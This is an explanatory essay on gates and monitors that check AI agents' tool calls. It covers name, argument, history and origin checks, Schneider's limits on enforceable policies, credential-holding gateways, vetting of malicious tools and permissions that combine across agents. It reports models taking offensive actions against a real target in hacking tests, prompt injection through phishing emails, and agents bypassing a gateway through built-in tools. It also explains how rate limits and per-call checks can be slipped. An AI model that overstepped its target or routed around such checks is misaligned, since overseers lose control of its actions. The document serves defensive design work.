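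A catalogue of action types would not have protected the company's website. The tests checked whether the models could carry out attacks, so any usable catalogue would have had to permit the actions involved. A catalogue of narrow actions might have prevented the upload to PyPI by leaving out package publishing, if the exercise did not require it. But models in such tests often have a general command line, as they did in the hacking exercises that Kassianik and colleagues ran, and a catalogue entry for it would be as broad as `code_exec`.

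A list of targets would have worked much better, because the organizers of an exercise know which machines belong to it. If *X* is the set of those machines, the rule becomes

> execute *a*(*x*) only if *a* ∈ *C* and *x* ∈ *X*

The network can enforce the second condition by refusing connections to any other address. A SOC could restrict `isolate_host` in the same way, with *X* containing only employees' laptops. Like Agent-Lock's tiers, such a list doesn't help with `block_domain`, since an attacker's domain won't be on it.

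Relying on the model to notice that a target is real would be risky. Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the situation was real and ran Claude Mythos 5 on the edited version. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic adds that the models never tried to do anything beyond solving their exercises and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such offensive actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

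A SOC agent does defensive work, but it depends just as much on what people tell it about its surroundings. If someone leaves the agent connected to the live security console during a simulated incident, `isolate_host(host = laptop-17)` will disconnect the real laptop.

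## What checking each call can and cannot enforce

Companies also use agents to answer customers, pay suppliers and update records, and a policy gate can check those calls just as it checks a SOC agent's. How much harm the gate prevents depends on what information each check uses. Consider a customer service agent with the catalogue

> *C* = {`read_record`, `issue_refund`, `send_email`}

The table lists five checks in order of how much information they need, starting with the least. Each example would pass all the checks above it.

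| Check | Execute *a*(*x*) only if | Call that the check refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Name | *a* ∈ *C* | `delete_record(customer = 311)` |
| Arguments | *x* ∈ *X*ₐ | `issue_refund(order = 8812, amount = 40000)`, when the limit is 200 |
| State | *ok*(*a*, *x*, *s*) | `issue_refund(order = 8812, amount = 150)`, when the customer never paid for the order |
| History | *ok*(*a*, *x*, *s*, *h*) | The same refund for a paid order, when the agent has already given that customer ten refunds today |
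| Origin | sources(*x*) ⊆ *T* | An email to one customer that contains text from another customer's record |

Here *X*ₐ is the set of permitted arguments for the action *a*, *s* is the current state of the company's systems, and *h* is the list of the agent's earlier calls. *T* is the set of sources the call's contents may come from, and *ok* is a rule the company writes.

Only the name check works from a short list that stays correct until the tools change. The state check needs current order records, and the origin check needs software that tracks where each piece of text came from. Agent-Lock uses all these kinds of information, but nobody has tested its sequence rules.

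*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a gate in daily use in work-order software for businesses with many stores. The gate covers 85 tools and checks each call's format, whether the agent's role may use the tool, and whether the object belongs to the right part of the company. For example, a store manager's agent can search only its own store's repair tickets. The gate then estimates the risk and requests approval if the risk is high.

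Pan and Hou also stopped requiring the model to supply exact identifiers. The agent can write "downtown branch", and ordinary software looks up the store or prompts the agent to choose between two matches. In a test of 50 tasks, tasks with invented or wrong identifiers fell from 14 to 2, and completed tasks rose from 32 to 44. The new tools also returned more guidance after each call, so the lookup may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the approach is a promising way to avoid confusing laptop-17 with laptop-71, because the model no longer has to supply the ID.

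### One catalogue entry and 5,000 calls

A catalogue lists types of action, while the damage depends on the calls. The number of different calls that pass the name and argument checks is

> Σ |*X*ₐ|, summed over every *a* in *C*

Suppose a company has 5,000 computers and its catalogue contains only `isolate_host`, with no limit on the target. The manager who approved that entry has approved 5,000 different calls. At one call per second, the agent could take the whole company offline in 83 minutes, and every call would be allowed. If an action takes two arguments, the number of permitted calls is the product of the options for each, so an agent that can email any of 2,000 documents to any of 5,000 people has 10 million permitted calls.

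A list of permitted targets reduces the number of computers the agent can isolate, but that number can still be too large. If the list includes 4,500 ordinary laptops, the agent can isolate all of them. Each call might be reasonable by itself, so the gate needs a history check to count them.

A gate can easily miss this under the risk rules that Pan and Hou use. A call's risk rises one level if it affects more than 10 records, rises another if it is a batch of more than five, and falls one level if it affects exactly one record. A medium-risk action on 50 records therefore needs approval, whereas 50 separate calls with one record each are all low-risk and run immediately. None of the published risk factors counts earlier calls. An agent can get around the rule without malice, because working through a list one item at a time is normal.

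Under an hourly budget of ten isolations, the agent would need almost three weeks to isolate all 5,000 computers.

### What a monitor cannot make an agent do

Even a gate with perfect information can only stop things from happening. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out exactly what this means for software that watches a program's steps and halts the program before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or might have done instead. Schneider proved that the monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

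1. It judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They require that something bad never happens, as in "Never isolate the payroll server." Isolating the server would permanently violate this rule for that run, but the monitor can prevent the violation by halting the agent just before that step.

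"Contain the attack" fails the second condition. Suppose containment means isolating laptop-17, resetting d.moreau's account and blocking the attacker's domain. After the first call, the agent has not yet satisfied the rule, but two more calls would satisfy it. Halting the agent at this point would leave the containment incomplete, but if the monitor lets it continue, the agent may still stop on its own. A catalogue therefore cannot make an agent finish a containment, or even start one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, investigated 15 simulated attacks without acting on any of them, so there was no action for a gate to refuse.

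In Schneider's example from online commerce, a monitor can ensure that once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except deliver the service. It can't ensure delivery, because the seller can stop acting. Similarly, when an agent cancels the payroll program's access key and must then issue a new one, the gate can refuse every other call until the agent issues the new key, but it can't make the agent issue it.

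A monitor also cannot enforce deadlines. "Isolate the laptop within ten minutes" is a safety property, since a missed deadline is a definite bad event that cannot be undone, but time keeps passing after the monitor halts the agent. Schneider points out that a monitor could enforce a limit counted in program steps instead of seconds. For an agent, the rule might be "make no more than 15 calls before isolating the laptop". The monitor would enforce this by halting the agent after the fifteenth call, which would satisfy the rule but leave the laptop connected.

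Most gates refuse a call and let the agent try something else instead of halting it. According to Schneider, a monitor that can do both can't enforce any more rules than one that can only halt the agent. To get a containment finished, the SOC needs something that can act, such as a timer that pages an analyst if the domain is still open after ten minutes, or a playbook engine that makes the remaining calls itself.

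### Two permitted calls and one leak

A check without memory is weaker than Schneider's monitor because it compares every call to the same fixed set of allowed calls, regardless of what the agent did earlier. If it allows both `read_record(customer = 311)` and an email to an outside address, the agent can read the customer's private details and then send them to a stranger. To prevent this with such a check, the company would have to block one of the two calls entirely.

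A monitor can stop the leak by remembering a single fact. Schneider gives the example of a monitor that forbids sending messages after reading a file. It starts in a state that allows everything, moves to a second state when the program reads a file, and refuses every message from then on. Basin et al. (2012) note that monitors can enforce rules of this kind, which depend on what a program has already accessed.

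*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests how much such rules matter. In one scenario, an agent uses one tool to read a company database and another to update a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Both tools are harmless and both calls are permitted, but together they send database records to an outside service. The test had 12 scenarios with a single call and 8 with several. With all its rules, the paper's system judged all 20 correctly. A version without the rules about combinations still judged all 12 single calls correctly, but it allowed four harmful sequences and judged only the other four correctly. The perfect score means little, because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together, but the drop shows that good checks on single calls don't make up for missing rules about sequences.

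The rule "no email after reading a record" would stop a customer service agent from doing its job, because the agent has to read a customer's record to answer the customer. The company could let the agent email only the customer whose record it has read. But once the agent has read two customers' records, the history no longer shows which one the text of an email came from, and the company would need an origin check to find out.

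*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that does this. In its example, an agent may send a public summary of a confidential report to a colleague called Alice, once. Instead of handling the text itself, the agent passes the gate a reference to a stored value, and the gate looks up which tool produced that value. The gate lets the summary go to the address listed for Alice in the company directory. It refuses the full report, an unrelated public text and a second attempt, even if the first one failed. But if someone has tampered with the directory, the gate will apply its rules correctly and still let the summary go to the wrong person.

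These rules are hard to get right. The first version required the email's text to come from the summary tool but didn't specify what that tool had to summarize. An attacker's text could go through the same tool, pass the check and use up the task's single-use permission. Shivakumar and colleagues closed the gap by adding a rule about the tool's input.

Agent-Lock's sample code lets the model name the source of its own evidence. *Trident* (2026) describes a design that avoids this weakness by having a monitor log the tool, record and field that each value came from. The model's own statement about a source doesn't count as evidence.

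Origin checks work best when the agent passes values along unchanged. If the model reads two records and then writes an email in its own words, any sentence could depend on either record. It is safest to assume the email depends on both, but then the origin check refuses as much as the history check did.

No monitor of Schneider's kind can enforce exactly the rule that no information leaks. Suppose the agent sends one of two standard replies, depending on whether a customer is in debt. Neither reply contains anything from the customer's record, but a reader who knows the pattern can tell whether the customer is in debt. To detect this leak, the monitor would have to compare the reply with the one the agent would have sent to a customer without debts, but it observes only the run that happened. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule, so they also block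 some harmless messages.

### A gateway that holds the rules and the passwords

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a complete gateway that companies can put between their agents and their systems. It runs on a separate computer, so an agent cannot read or change its rules. A call goes through these stages:

1. The gateway identifies the person the agent is working for. Each message from a user carries a cryptographic signature, which only that user's secret key can produce, and the agent's calls have to refer to the latest signed message.
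2. A role rule determines whether that person may use the tool. If the rules don't mention a tool, the gateway refuses it.
3. Argument rules limit file locations, web addresses, message recipients and the amount of data a call may write.
4. A rate limit caps the number of calls to each tool in a fixed period.
5. The gateway records its decision in a log that reveals later changes. If it allows the call, it can add the necessary password and forward the call.

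These stages check names, arguments and a little history. The rate limit counts calls without checking their order, and Kodathala acknowledges that several permitted calls can still be harmful in combination. A limit for a fixed period also allows a burst of calls around each reset. If the count restarts every hour, an agent limited to ten calls an hour can make ten at 10:59 and ten more at 11:00.

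Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks, running each attack five times. Claude Fable 5 never attempted a dangerous call, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each attempted dangerous calls in five of the eight attacks. The gateway blocked every dangerous call. As Kodathala says, this follows almost directly from the set-up, because every attack needed a tool reserved for the system's owner and the caller was never the owner. The result does show that a company can change models without changing which of these calls get through. The gateway takes at most 0.03 milliseconds to make its decision.

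The signatures help against impersonation. Kodathala compared the full design with argument rules alone on nine cases based on real incidents with agents. The full design blocked all nine, while the argument rules blocked four. In the other five, an outsider claimed the owner's authority and asked for something the owner was allowed to do.

But signatures don't protect the SOC from an instruction planted in a phishing email. A real analyst asked the agent to investigate, so the calls it makes after reading the email carry that analyst's authority. Kodathala writes that only the argument and rate rules limit such an attack. An agent that starts work on an alert at night has no analyst's message to refer to, so the alerting software would need its own key and role.

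A second test fits the phishing case better. It used simulated bank customers whose agents read messages with planted instructions, and the gateway's main rule was a list of known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but neither of the two models tested had completed an attack without it, so there was little to prevent. The gateway also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that the models completed fell from 100% to 80%. The size of that drop means little because a single task caused it, but a list of known payees will block every first payment to a new payee, legitimate or not.

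### Every route to the API

These checks work only if the agent's calls reach the gateway. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala left their built-in tools for files, web access and system commands switched on alongside the gateway. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request.

Security engineers call the missing requirement complete mediation, meaning that every access to every object must be checked. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it as a design principle. It is hard to meet. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including ways deep in the system. For example, an agent that checks a suspicious web address with an outside reputation service sends that address to the service. The address can contain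 a customer's name or a password, so a lookup that seems read-only can disclose private data.

Kodathala offers three remedies for the bypass. The weakest is a program that inspects the agent's settings and raises an error if a built-in tool overlaps with the gateway. A stronger one is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep all passwords on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after allowing it. An agent that finds another route to the customer database then has no password to log in with. This makes the gateway a valuable target, since anyone who takes control of it gets both the passwords and the rules.

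Keeping passwords away from the agent matters because the permissions attached to them are usually much broader than what a catalogue allows. Surapani and colleagues point out that a standard permission such as `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient or the task. An agent that holds this permission itself can bypass the gate and email anyone, because the company's recipient rules apply only to calls that pass through the gate. Where a system supports narrower permissions, the company should use them too, so that an agent that bypasses the gate can do less.

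Some agents bypass the gateway because nobody has registered them. An employee may connect an assistant to company systems with a shared key, and those systems can't tell its calls from any other use of that key. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome controls encourage this, and recommend making registration easy. A very strict catalogue could leave a company with a few well-controlled agents and many it doesn't know about.

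### Tools that do more than they declare

A gate also relies on each tool doing only what its name suggests. Suppose the `convert_pdf` tool in a catalogue converts a document correctly but also sends a copy to a stranger. The gate approves the call because the name and arguments are valid, and the tool itself then sends the copy.

Ravindran and Deochake tested ways of catching such tools before a company adds them. They used eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants, which kept the original descriptions and visible functions but did something harmful as well. One variant was a PDF converter like the one above. ToolGuardian compares what a tool declares with what it does, and applies written rules to any difference. The researchers gave it more evidence in stages:

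| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 | 5 |
| Also the tool's requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Also its effects in a test run with simulated services | 6 | 0 |
| Also its source code | 7 | 2 |

Descriptions were useless, as expected, since the malicious tools copied them. The test run gave the best balance, with 14 of the 16 tools judged correctly, but an ordinary test run won't expose a tool that misbehaves only on a particular input. Reading the source code exposed one more malicious tool but also led ToolGuardian to reject two harmless ones with powerful functions. ToolGuardian also restricted every harmless tool it didn't reject. With only 16 tools, a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

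Testing a broad tool such as `code_exec` in advance is not enough, because each command can do something different. *Tether* (2026) first runs every command in a temporary copy of the agent's files, then applies the rules to what the command did. This could make a general command line much easier to control, though it should work best for changes to files. If a command isolates a laptop through a security console, the effect happens on another machine, so a copy of the agent's files can't show it in advance.

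### Permissions that combine across agents

Suppose a help-desk agent can only create tickets, and a second agent reads those tickets and can isolate computers. An outsider who persuades the help-desk agent to write a convincing ticket may get a computer isolated. The first gate allows `create_ticket`, the second allows `isolate_host`, and neither has a record of the whole sequence, so the help-desk agent can in effect do more than its catalogue lists.

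Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to look for such combinations before switching the agents on. The analysis draws a possible link from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. Agents that can message each other get links in both directions, because even a reply can carry instructions. It then calculates how far apart in the organization the resources are that the two agents use:

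> distance = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth, in the organization chart, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and is higher for sensitive resources. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. With *F* = 1.75, a resource in Finance and one in Engineering are 1.75 / 8 ≈ 0.22 apart. Two resources in the same small finance team, at depth 3, are 1.75 / 128 ≈ 0.014 apart.

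The analysis keeps a link if the largest relevant distance reaches a threshold that the company chooses. It then searches the remaining links, including indirect ones, for three patterns:

- An agent that can approve access influences the agent that would use it.
- An agent that wants access influences the agent that decides on it.
- An agent's influence extends across two areas that the company wants to keep apart.

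One pair of agents in the example shows the second pattern. One agent requests the release of a resource and also writes the evidence that the other reads when deciding whether to release it. Neither agent has unusually broad permissions, so both would probably pass if reviewed separately.

However, the threshold could hide the help-desk problem. If the tickets and everything else the two agents use belong to one IT department, the distance may be too small for the link to count. The formula also depends only on where resources are, so reading a record and deleting it score the same. Parisel illustrates the theory with a made-up example but doesn't test it on a real company, where the results would depend on an accurate map of resources and permissions. A company with only a few agents might find most of the same problems by listing which agents write and read each resource.

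### False refusals, upkeep and broad entries

Stricter checks refuse more legitimate work, as the blocked payment showed. In Pan and Hou's system, the effect was small. Over four weeks, the gate needlessly escalated 23 of the 1,247 calls that changed something, or 1.8%. One of the 23 came from a manager whose new role was missing a setting. The same company designed the software's tools and rules together, so a company that puts a gate in front of other vendors' products would probably see a higher rate.

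Somebody also has to keep the rules current. Vendors change their APIs, staff change roles, and each new tool can combine with the old ones. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool or a tool's description changes, because the agent's powers can grow without any change to its code. Parisel's analysis also has to be rerun whenever permissions or resources change.

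Even a change that only adds permissions can break a legitimate task. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to delete file A and then file B. The gate searches the agent's permissions in order. The first allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. Suppose somebody widens the first permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, the gate uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The task fails, and the agent could now delete A twice, which nobody intended.

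Agenra includes a mathematical check for such changes. On 51 rule changes that the researchers wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that kept every existing task working and none of the 30 that broke one. But a change that keeps every task working can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on Alice's report from one email to two breaks no task but permits a second email. A company therefore has to test separately for broken tasks and for newly permitted harmful calls.

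All this work gives administrators a strong incentive to write broad entries. When an agent's job fails because the allow-list is missing one operation, permitting a whole group is quicker than adding operations one by one. Pan and Hou's naming scheme makes this easy, since the single entry `ticket.*` permits every operation whose name begins with "ticket". Like a deny-list, the entry also permits any ticket operation the vendor adds later, such as `ticket.delete_all`.
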